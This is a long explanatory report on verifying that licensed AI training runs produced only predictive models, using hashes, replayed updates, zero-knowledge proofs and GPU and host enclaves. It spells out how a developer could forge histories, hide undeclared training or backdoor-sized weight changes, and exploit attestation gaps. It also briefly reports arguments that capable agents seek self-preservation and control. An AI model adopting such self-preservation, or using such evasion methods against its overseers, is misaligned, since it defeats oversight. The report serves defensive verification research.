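# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for attesting exempted AI training runs

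## The claim a licensed developer would have to prove

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into AI chips or fitted around them that give outsiders evidence of what the hardware has done or limit what it can do. AI governance researchers study them mainly as a way for companies or states that distrust one another to check promises about AI development. For example, governments could restrict agentic AI (systems that act in pursuit of goals) but license exceptions for training runs that produce only a predictor, a model that estimates probabilities or explains data. A licensed developer would then have to show that its chips ran the predictive training it declared and nothing else. This would mean proving several separate claims, and hardware can help with some of them far more than with others.

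### Why exempt predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for treating predictors differently. It attributes the danger to the combination of great capability and agency. An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings, because both help it achieve that goal. The paper traces unwanted goals to two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to maximise expected reward, and the model may find ways to collect reward that nobody intended. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people say and do, and the model may also reproduce human self-interest.

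Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, has two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. The system is trained to give the correct probability of an answer, given the question and its context. They argue that this objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it, whereas today's systems tend to become more prone to deception as they grow. Scientist AI is still a research plan, and its firm guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, so any real system would be an approximation.

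Bengio and colleagues also make a political argument: they hope that if there is a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI, states may find it easier to agree on global rules against the dangerous way. A licence exemption for predictors is a natural next step, because a restriction that covered them too would forbid the safe alternative that was supposed to make it acceptable. The main reason for caution, which appears in the same paper, is that someone can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and feeding back what happened. The paper proposes addressing this with technical guardrails, security around the system and law. So even if a run trains only a predictor, as the developer claims, that doesn't settle what people will do with the model afterwards.

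### No law contains the exemption yet

No public draft treaty and no public American or British bill appears to exempt predictors as a class, though EU and Chinese law may differ. The nearest match is a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its Article IV, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training) and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. An executive council could grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and the draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions depend on what the activity is for, not on whether the system is an agent. A self-driving car is an agent under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because it observes its environment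 and acts in it to reach a destination.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a separate draft for an agreement between the United States and China. It has the same thresholds, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's technical body could authorise specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Under the draft, a monitored facility must shut down if inspectors cannot confirm what its chips are doing.

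The national bills define what they ban by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026, and it remains in committee. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It mentions no exemption for predictors. The bill also outlaws systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Bengio and colleagues list help with AI research among the three main uses of a Scientist AI, so the bill might outlaw a predictor that worked as they hope, even if it were not an agent. The campaign group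 ControlAI drafted the British bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, though bills of its type rarely become law. Its test is whether a system could neutralise or circumvent human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The licence and its wording are therefore hypothetical, and no legislator has yet had to define "predictive".

### What happens inside a training cluster

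Developers train large models on clusters of hundreds to many thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The accelerators sit in servers alongside host processors, ordinary computer chips that run the operating system, fetch data and issue instructions. Memory beside each accelerator holds intermediate results and some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a server or rack, and a slower network connects the servers to one another.

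In a typical training step, the host processors load a batch of data and pass it to the accelerators. The accelerators run the model on the batch, measure the error in its output and calculate the gradients, which are the small changes to each weight that would reduce that error. They exchange gradients over the network, combine them and update the weights. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. At intervals the cluster saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 140 gigabytes, plus the extra values needed to resume training.

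Very little in this loop is specific to prediction. In a reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates outputs, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The accelerators still multiply matrices and the network still carries gradients, so the two workloads are hard to tell apart from outside. It also matters that the developer owns the host processors, which write most of the logs.

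### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

In research on verification, the party that makes a claim is called the prover and the party that checks it is called the verifier. Here the prover is the licensed developer, or the state behind it, and the verifier might be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state. The prover wants to keep its code, data and weights secret, but the verifier doesn't want to rely on records from the prover's own machines. Most technical proposals are meant to satisfy both parties.

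The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size, including that 140-gigabyte checkpoint, into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can send the verifier a hash of every checkpoint as the run proceeds without revealing any weights. If the verifier later inspects a checkpoint, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one the developer sent. A match shows that the file is the one the developer committed to at the time, but not that its contents are true, because a developer can hash an invented log too.

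A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. If a chip is the signer, the private key must be stored inside it. That key and the first code the chip runs when it powers on form the root of trust. The manufacturer vouches for the public key. The first code hashes or checks the next layer of firmware (the chip's low-level software) before handing over control, and that layer can do the same for the one above it. The chip can then sign a statement of its identity and the software loaded on it, which is the basic form of remote attestation.

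Every later signature can be trusted only if that first key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the private key from a chip that reports its own location can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If the chip reports its workload, that person could also sign for training that never took place. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer as well, which is awkward if the manufacturer comes from the other side's country.

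### Five claims in one

Verifiers cannot yet reliably tell whether a finished model is an agent by examining it, though that would be simpler than checking how it was trained. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party. It describes better prospects for verifying facts about how a developer made the model, such as the amount of computing power used and the origin of the data. The verifier therefore has to rely on the history of the training run. "Only the declared predictive workload ran" breaks down into five claims about that history.

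1. The chip is genuine and runs known firmware. A counterfeit or altered accelerator could sign anything.
2. The recorded code and data are what ran. The record is the training transcript: the code, the order of the data, the settings and the checkpoints said to have produced the model.
3. Nothing else ran on the declared chips during the licensed period. This is full accounting.
4. The released weights are the ones the recorded run produced. This is the output link, and without it a developer could complete an honest run, file the paperwork and release a different model.
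5. The recorded workload is what the licence means by predictive.

The developer would have to account for all its computing, because a small unexplained share could hide a prohibited run. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. At this rate 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. Both draft treaties prohibit post-training, the stage where developers usually apply reinforcement learning, at 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same cluster a little under three days. A developer with flawless records for nine-tenths of a licensed month could therefore still have fitted a prohibited stage into the remainder. Scher and Thiergart call the general remedy "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the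 data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. They call that argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying work. It also covers only the chips the verifier knows about, so they would look for undeclared chips separately, by tracking chips through the supply chain.

A run can satisfy the first four claims and still fail the one about the licence's meaning. Suppose a developer declares that it will train a model to predict the next entry in a set of computer logs. The logs record millions of sessions in which software agents carried out tasks, and each session opens with a score for how well the agent did. The chips are genuine, the transcript is exact, the register accounts for every chip-hour and the released weights match the final checkpoint. The training objective is prediction throughout. Yet anyone who opens a new session with the highest score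 and lets the model continue will get the actions of a successful agent. By learning to predict agents, the model has learned a policy, which is Bengio and colleagues' term for an agent's strategy for pursuing its goals.

Whether this run breaks the licence depends on what the licence means by "predictive". If the word refers to the mathematical objective, the developer has complied. If it excludes training a model to choose actions toward goals, the developer has not. The second reading is more sensible, given why anyone would want the exemption. A chip could attest to every byte it processed without settling which reading is correct. An exact transcript would still be useful because it would at least let the two sides argue about the right dataset.

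### Detecting a violation and preventing one

Verification produces evidence about what has happened. Scher and Thiergart define it as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations, and they deliberately leave enforcement aside. Enforcement in hardware means blocking future use, for example with a chip that will not run without a current licence. Some devices could do both, but a device or process can do one well and still fail at the other. An audit that uncovers a forbidden training stage a month later may be excellent verification, but by then the weights exist and the developer may have copied them elsewhere. A chip that stops working when its licence lapses prevents further training but may give the verifier no evidence about the training it has already done.

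Which of the two matters more depends on the adversary. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt one breaks the rules openly and accepts the consequences. Imperfect evidence can still deter a covert adversary. Suppose the verifier catches cheating with probability p, and cheating brings a gain G if undetected and a loss L if caught. The adversary expects to gain from cheating only while (1 − p)G exceeds pL, so deterrence requires p to be greater than G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the break-even chance of detection is 20%. If a state thinks the gain is worth nine times the loss, as it might if it expects a decisive military advantage, the figure is 90%. The model is crude, since neither side would know these numbers, but it shows why a check that suffices for a company under domestic law may be too weak between rival states.

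Detection adds little against an adversary that acts openly. Scher and Thiergart expect attempts to subvert an international ban on large training runs to be covert, which seems right for as long as the agreement holds. But MIRI's draft allows a state to withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the other parties may take steps to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A state could also hide a forbidden run only until it finished, since by then it would have the weights and little further use for the licence.

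## Training logs checked by replay

A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Given the code, data, settings and a saved checkpoint, someone with similar hardware can train from that checkpoint and see whether they reach the next one. This is the most direct way to check that the recorded code and data were the ones used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) includes replay in the first full scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. The scheme is meant both for governments checking companies and for states checking one another.

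### Shavit's scheme

In Shavit's scheme, the accelerator's firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it as evidence for an inspector to collect. The developer doesn't know in advance when this will happen, so it can't load harmless weights for the snapshot. Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each snapshot covers only the part that one chip holds.

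Meanwhile, the developer keeps a training transcript of every run. Inspectors pick chips at random, read out the stored hashes, and ask the developer to name the run and step behind each one and produce weights with the same hash. If the developer can't, the chip may have run something undeclared. Even if the developer can, the transcript might still be fabricated, so the verifier reruns some segments to check that the declared code and data produce the declared weights. Shavit would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could gather a large stock of chips outside the system.

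Inspectors would not need to visit many chips. If a hidden run used a fraction f of the declared chips, and each of them recorded at least one snapshot during the run, a random sample of s chips would miss it with a probability of about (1 − f)^s. If the run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including one that took part, whether the cluster has 2,000 chips or 200,000. If the run used 1%, the sample has to be about 300. These figures assume that the chips record snapshots often enough to capture the run. A prohibited post-training stage of 10²³ FLOP would take 1,000 chips less than three days, so firmware that recorded a hash once a month would usually miss it.

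The scheme also relies on firmware that the developer cannot alter, and on a way to tell a true transcript from a false one. Shavit defined the second problem without solving it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) took it up in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, where they tried to establish which data a developer had used to produce a given set of weights.

### Why an honest replay doesn't match exactly

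Two training runs with the same code, data and settings usually end with slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the total of a long sum depends on the order in which they add the numbers. An accelerator splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive. The differences are tiny at first but grow because each training step builds on the weights from the one before.

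A hash matches only an exact copy, so a developer that deleted its weights couldn't rely on regenerating them later. It would have to save the weights at each snapshot, perhaps on a signal the chip gives after recording the hash, when the developer can no longer change anything. The verifier would then check that the saved weights match the chip's hash exactly and the replay approximately.

Choi and colleagues use a tolerance for the approximate comparison. Call the weights at the start of a segment W₀, the reported weights at its end W, and the weights that the replay reaches Ŵ. The reproduction error is

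‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

which is the gap between the two end points as a share of the distance that training moved the weights. The verifier accepts the segment if this error is below a threshold ε. If the threshold is too low, honest developers fail, and if it's too high, dishonest ones get room to work in. A developer could make changes smaller than the tolerance, and Choi and colleagues concede that their protocol can't detect small modifications to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Engineers can shrink the problem at its source. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list work that makes repeated runs reproducible by removing the hardware's nondeterminism.

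Replaying a whole training run would settle most questions about it, but a government that replayed every run in full would need as much computing power for audits as all its developers combined. So the verifier has to choose a few segments to replay, and the developer may try to make any segments that show a violation look like the rest.

### Forged histories

A developer can easily invent a false training history if the verifier sets no rules. For example, it can claim that training started from what are really the final weights. It can also choose a supposedly random starting point close to the weights it wants to reach, or construct batches of artificial data whose gradients push the model toward those weights. In the last two cases a replay could succeed, because the false run would produce the weights the developer claims.

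Choi and colleagues block these forgeries by preventing the developer from choosing the initial weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a short random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. Public algorithms then generate both the weights and the order from that seed. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. The developer has to fix the data before it can know the weights, so it can't tailor a batch to the weights that batch will update.

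A model does unusually well, for a while, on examples it has just seen. The verifier uses this effect to check that the model trained on the declared data in the declared order. The effect is measured as the model's average error on data held back from training minus its error on the example in question. In honest runs, this difference peaks at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the example and then fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint, for instance by averaging two others, the peak is missing. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000, and public checkpoints from the Pythia family of models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weakened near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computing as the original run, not counting any replay.

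For a licensed predictor, the most worrying forgery is training on undeclared data in addition to everything the developer declared. This is also the hardest forgery for the memory test, which finds nothing wrong because the declared data left its usual trace and the verifier doesn't have the undeclared data to test. Replay can detect the extra data if the verifier picks the right segment. When the team secretly added data to one segment (either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code), the replayed weights ended up measurably further from the reported ones than hardware noise would explain. If the developer spread the extra data over much of the run, a few randomly chosen segments should include some of it. If it packed a lot into one segment, the verifier can look for an unusually large change in the weights there. Both checks miss a modest amount of extra data in a few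 segments.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run and the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. This is a serious gap in most settings, but it might be useful for a licence that permits only prediction. The terms could require the developer to commit to the whole dataset before the first step, which would rule out any run that needed fresh output from its own model. A developer could still prepare records of successful agents in advance and declare them as ordinary data, as in the earlier example of the computer logs, but the verifier could then find them in the dataset.

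Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the training data, code and weights and will keep them secret. A company might accept this arrangement with its own government, but rival states would probably need to replay segments on a cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that replays weight updates during the training run itself. The system is meant to make machine-learning research more reliable, not to verify treaties, but it addresses several of the difficulties above. A program that runs beside the training code logs every weight update and repeats a random 1% of them almost as soon as they happen. Because it replays single updates, it can spread its checks much more finely than a verifier working from checkpoints. In the GPT-2 experiment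 just described, the smallest piece that a verifier could replay from stored checkpoints was an eighteenth of the run.

The program begins each entry by committing to the current weights, the incoming batch of data and the optimiser state, which is a set of running averages that most training methods keep to decide how far to move the weights. After the training step runs, the program commits to the new weights and the new optimiser state. It then uses a hash of the log so far to compute whether to challenge the update. This comes last because a developer that knew which updates would escape checking could cheat only on those.

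If the program challenges the update, it restores the earlier state, reruns the declared update code and compares the results. The program signs each log entry with a single-use key, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without breaking the chain. The log also records a hash of any checkpoint that the developer wants to release. This hash provides the output link by letting the verifier check that the published weights belong to the logged run.

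Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma hash a much smaller sketch, which they make by multiplying each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. A change to the weights can leave the sketch the same, but only if it alters at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches, where l is the number of columns in the sketch. When the program replays an update, it compares the sketches, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

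They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, with 2.02 billion, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is practical, although this run used only two GPUs, and the overhead seems lowest when chips spend much of their time waiting for one another, because the program can copy data while they wait. With 1% of updates checked, the system was almost certain to catch data added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. The memory test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect the additions.

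The weak point is the checking program, which runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. They protect the signing keys by obfuscation, which means scrambling the program to make it hard to read or change, and they state as an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge, extract or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but obfuscation is a much weaker defence against a state, or a large company with a lot at stake, that has plenty of time to take the program apart.

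A hardware root of trust would help here. If the chip held the key and signed a measurement of the checking program at launch, the verifier could tell whether the genuine program had produced the log. The verifier would then rely on the chip and its manufacturer instead of the obfuscation.

The verifier also needs the starting weights and optimiser state. Liu and Sharma assume that inspection limits how much information a trainer can hide there. This is a large assumption for a predictor licence, because a developer could start from a model it had already trained as an agent, and inspection could easily miss this. A licence could avoid the problem by requiring random starting weights generated from the kind of seed that Choi and colleagues propose.

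### How many false updates escape

The case for random replay rests on a short calculation. If the verifier replays each update with probability p, a single false update escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false updates all escape with probability

(1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Under the deterrence thresholds worked out earlier, an adversary that stops cheating once the chance of detection reaches 20% could risk 22 false updates, and one that tolerates up to 90% could risk 229.

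The formula needs several things to be true:

- The draws are independent, and the developer learns of each one only after committing to the update.
- Every replay of a false update exposes it, so nothing can hide within the numerical tolerance.
- The developer can't abandon a run when a check catches it and quietly try again. Liu and Sharma register one attempt for each run and treat an aborted attempt as a failure.
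- The software that draws, replays and signs is honest.

Liu and Sharma prove a more cautious bound on detection, under which a log with at least k false updates passes with probability at most ε^k, where ε is the worst-case chance that a false update escapes. For an ordinary training step on undeclared data, ε is about 1 − p, because the step changes the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full. But a developer might alter only the weights, in a way that the sketch doesn't detect. The replay would then catch the change only if it affected the one randomly chosen weight. If the change affected 1,000 of 2 billion weights, challenging the update would reveal it only once in 2 million times, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. The evidence that the sketch resists such attacks is experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a model with 100 million weights to evade the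 published sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

The value assumed for k is more doubtful than the probability. Replay easily catches five hundred false updates, but a developer might need only one. It could do the undeclared training on other machines, then add the resulting change to the weights in a single step of the licensed run. At p = 0.01, replay would miss that step 99 times out of 100, and the theorem does not rule out this attack. A verifier with regular checkpoints could look for the sudden jump in the weights, as Choi and colleagues do when a developer joins two runs together. Verifiers should therefore use both methods, since replay is good at finding many small deviations and the jump test is good at finding a few large ones.

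### The run that isn't in the log

Even a perfect transcript covers only the run it describes. If a verifier replays every update of a licensed run and all of them match, the developer could still have trained a second model on chips that keep no log, or on the same chips during hours the log doesn't cover. More replay wouldn't reveal the second run, because it left no entries to replay. Replay can support the claim that the recorded code and data produced the released weights, but accounting for all of the developer's training also requires evidence about the chips.

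Shavit's snapshots provide some protection against an undeclared second run. A monitored chip produces them regardless of what it is running, so a second run on that chip can leave a hash that matches no transcript. Unmonitored chips have no such protection. His scheme deliberately excludes consumer devices and depends on supply-chain tracking to find the other chips.

A developer can also hide unlogged hours in an apparently full schedule by understating how fast its code runs. For example, the run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. If the developer claims that its code achieves only 36%, it can declare a run of about 32 days and finish the licensed work in nine-tenths of that time. That leaves about 77,000 chip-hours, enough to reach the draft treaties' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. A verifier could catch this by timing the replayed segments on identical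 hardware, but it would have to measure speed to within a few per cent, and real clusters lose time to crashes and slow networks.

An Alignment Forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, suggests requiring proofs that account for more than 95% of a cluster's computation. This would leave at most 5% for secretly generating rollouts, the trial sessions from which a model learns in reinforcement learning. On the cluster above, 5% of the month's computation is 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the treaty limit. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that worked under this constraint, unless AI sped up the research.

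### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier can use cryptography to check the computation without replaying it or seeing the data. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer writes the training step as a large system of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them, without disclosing the values. The verifier doesn't need similar hardware or have to trust a chip's manufacturer, so the method would suit rival states well.

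The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a proving time of two to four minutes for one step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That figure is for a kind of training that needs relatively little computing, in which the developer freezes the model and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step, also for small adapters, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, proving a month-long run would occupy the same cluster for about 80 years. Even proving a random 1% of the steps would take ten times as much computing as the run.

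Ordinary training, which changes every weight, is even harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving the full process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Its own method instead proves that a finished model, to which the developer has already committed, achieves a certain score on test data that the auditor chooses afterwards. The main operations take about two minutes to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. But the score doesn't show how the model was trained, since a predictor with a hidden reinforcement-learning stage could score just as well.

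Such proofs may become more practical. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, which they describe as a formal sketch, to make them feasible for frontier training with dedicated hardware. A practical proof would remove the need to trust the verifier with secrets or to trust the chip to protect a key. It would still certify only the computation that the developer chose to submit, so the verifier would need another way to find out what the rest of the chips were doing.

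## Remote attestation with secure enclaves on Nvidia accelerators

In Liu and Sharma's system, the program that logs and replays updates runs on a computer that the developer controls, and its only protection is that its code is scrambled. Processor makers already sell stronger protection in the form of secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want the company's staff to see their data. A licensed developer could use one to show a regulator that nobody, including the developer, changed the training program after it started. The hardware provides the evidence through remote attestation.

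An AI server needs two enclaves, because the GPU does the arithmetic but a program on the host processor controls it. Nvidia has offered a confidential computing mode on its data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation, and the mode works only alongside an enclave on the host.

### The key in the GPU

Nvidia has published little about how this mode works inside the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

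During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique, secret device identity key into fuses on the GPU. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, and further certificates link that one to the company's root certificate.

When the GPU powers on, code that nobody can rewrite starts the usual chain of checks, in which each layer of firmware must have Nvidia's signature before it can run. The chip also measures the firmware by hashing it, then combines the hash with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the public half of the attestation key, which ties the GPU's later reports to one physical chip and the firmware it booted.

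### The enclave on the host

Intel's version for the host processor, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The server's ordinary management software still starts the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time, but can access only encrypted data. As the virtual machine launches, a trusted Intel module hashes its initial contents to produce the launch measurement.

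Software inside the virtual machine can then request a signed report, called a quote. The processor gathers the launch measurement, a measurement of Intel's module and a field that the software can fill with its own data, and adds a code that only this processor can compute. A separate Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the contents. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) sets out the steps that link the certificate for the quoting enclave's key back to Intel.

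The two enclaves connect when the Nvidia driver starts inside the virtual machine. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. These keys prevent the operator from reading or changing data as it passes between the host and the GPU.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, so that the operator can't reply with an old report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with its attestation key. The checking software follows the certificates back to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements in the report with the values that Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware and drivers.

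The verifier also needs the Intel quote and some assurance that it and the GPU's report come from the same system. Otherwise an operator could pair an honest virtual machine with a report from a GPU in use elsewhere. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report in the quote's free field, so that a single Intel signature covers both.

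| Who signs | When | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At manufacture | The GPU's public identity key |
| The GPU's identity key | At boot | The public attestation key, which depends on the firmware |
| The GPU's attestation key | When the verifier asks | The nonce, hashes of firmware and settings, and the driver and firmware versions |
| Intel's quoting enclave | When software in the virtual machine asks | The launch measurement, a measurement of Intel's module, and the data in the free field |

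On Nvidia's H100, the driver and GPU probably agree on the session keys at startup, before anyone has checked an attestation report. Gu and colleagues observed this sequence on an H100 and found that the check comes before the user switches the GPU into its "ready" state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states instead that the GPU releases the keys only after the attestation passes, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation.

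The key that decrypts a model's weights matters more in commercial use. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) recommends that the model's owner release this key only after verifying the enclave. This protects the owner from a dishonest cloud company but helps a regulator much less, because the licensed developer already has its own data and weights and can use them on any other machine.

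All of these signatures describe the machine at or near launch, before it has processed any training data. Gloria Z points out that environment variables, feature flags and other settings can change what a program does without changing its hash, unless the designers included them in the measurement. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system after launch could also replace programs that the hardware has already measured.

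### From a launch to a training run

A developer can attest to the training itself by launching a program that measures the run and puts its findings in the quote's free field, which is signed with the rest of the quote. The launch measurement identifies the measuring program. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind with Intel TDX and one H100.

A request to the system specifies an operation, such as training, and includes a fresh challenge and the inputs. The program hashes the inputs as it loads them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. It then puts the operation's name, the challenge and all the hashes into the free field and obtains a quote, so Intel's signature is added only once, after the operation has finished.

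For training, the hashes cover the dataset, the model's architecture, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) and the finished model. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation. A verifier that accepts the quote learns that a known training function turned those inputs into that model. This supports both the record of the run and the output link without requiring the verifier to see the data or the weights.

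The system can also attest dataset preparation, dataset summary statistics, fine-tuning, compression, test scores and answers to users. The record for fine-tuning includes the starting model and the type of fine-tuning, which the program picks from a fixed list. A verifier can trace a model from raw data to release by matching the output hash of each record to the input hash of the next.

Remote attestation could help with a problem Liu and Sharma left open, that a developer might start from a model it had already trained as an agent. Chantasantitam and colleagues define training as starting from an architecture, not from existing weights. If the measured program generates the initial weights, the developer cannot supply trained ones.

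### Hashing a dataset in any order

A large dataset may not fit in the enclave's protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the enclave hashed the whole dataset first and trained on it afterwards, the operator could swap records in between, so the enclave has to hash each record as it reads it for training. But training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order, so two runs on the same data would produce different hashes.

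Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with an incremental multiset hash. A function h turns each record b into a number, and the enclave multiplies these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime q:

MSH = ∏ h(b)^(m_b) mod q,

where m_b is the number of times that the enclave read record b. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, and the enclave needs to store only the running product. If training passes over the dataset twice, every exponent is 2.

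The operator might still return the wrong record when the enclave requests one, which would change the training order without changing the product. To prevent this, the program joins each record to its index before hashing. If it requests record 12 and the disk returns record 7, it hashes the contents of record 7 with the number 12, and the product no longer matches. The final hash doesn't show the training order, so a verifier that needs to know it has to establish it from the measured code and settings.

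In the main training test, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights was trained on a large collection of books in just under seven hours. The measurements added 0.014% to the training time when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 5.6% when it stayed on disk. Fine-tuning three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer. Preparing a dataset on disk took 38% longer, because the multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, however little other work the record needs. Larger models spend more time on each record, so the relative overhead should fall as models grow. All of these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs used it too.

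Chantasantitam and colleagues also verified with a security protocol analysis tool that an operator who controls the server's software can't forge or replay a report. The proof depends on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware working as described, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing and patterns of memory use.

Research by Gu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the assumption about Nvidia's hardware. They found that the H100 encrypted the commands it received from the driver but left some of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and changeable, so an operator might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs, because too much of the software is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia, but a rival state would probably want to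 inspect that path before trusting a report about a training run.

### Speed, and the problem of many servers

Confidential computing is now fast enough for training within one server. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, compared runs with and without the protection on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference, which means running a finished model, was about 1 to 3% slower with the protection on. Training steps for models with 41 and about 43 billion weights took 11 to 13% longer in the standard number format. In a more compact format, training steps took 24% longer. An 11 to 13% slowdown would extend a 29-day licensed run to 32 or 33 days.

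The protection barely slowed the arithmetic. The extra time in training came from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange with one another, so a test on a single GPU gives a poor estimate of the slowdown in a large run. The slowdown also depended heavily on software. One inference setup lost 34 to 39% of its speed until engineers changed how it copied data, and a similar single-GPU setup with those changes lost almost nothing. A developer could therefore understate its speed to hide spare hours and blame encryption, unless the verifier knew the true slowdown for that exact configuration.

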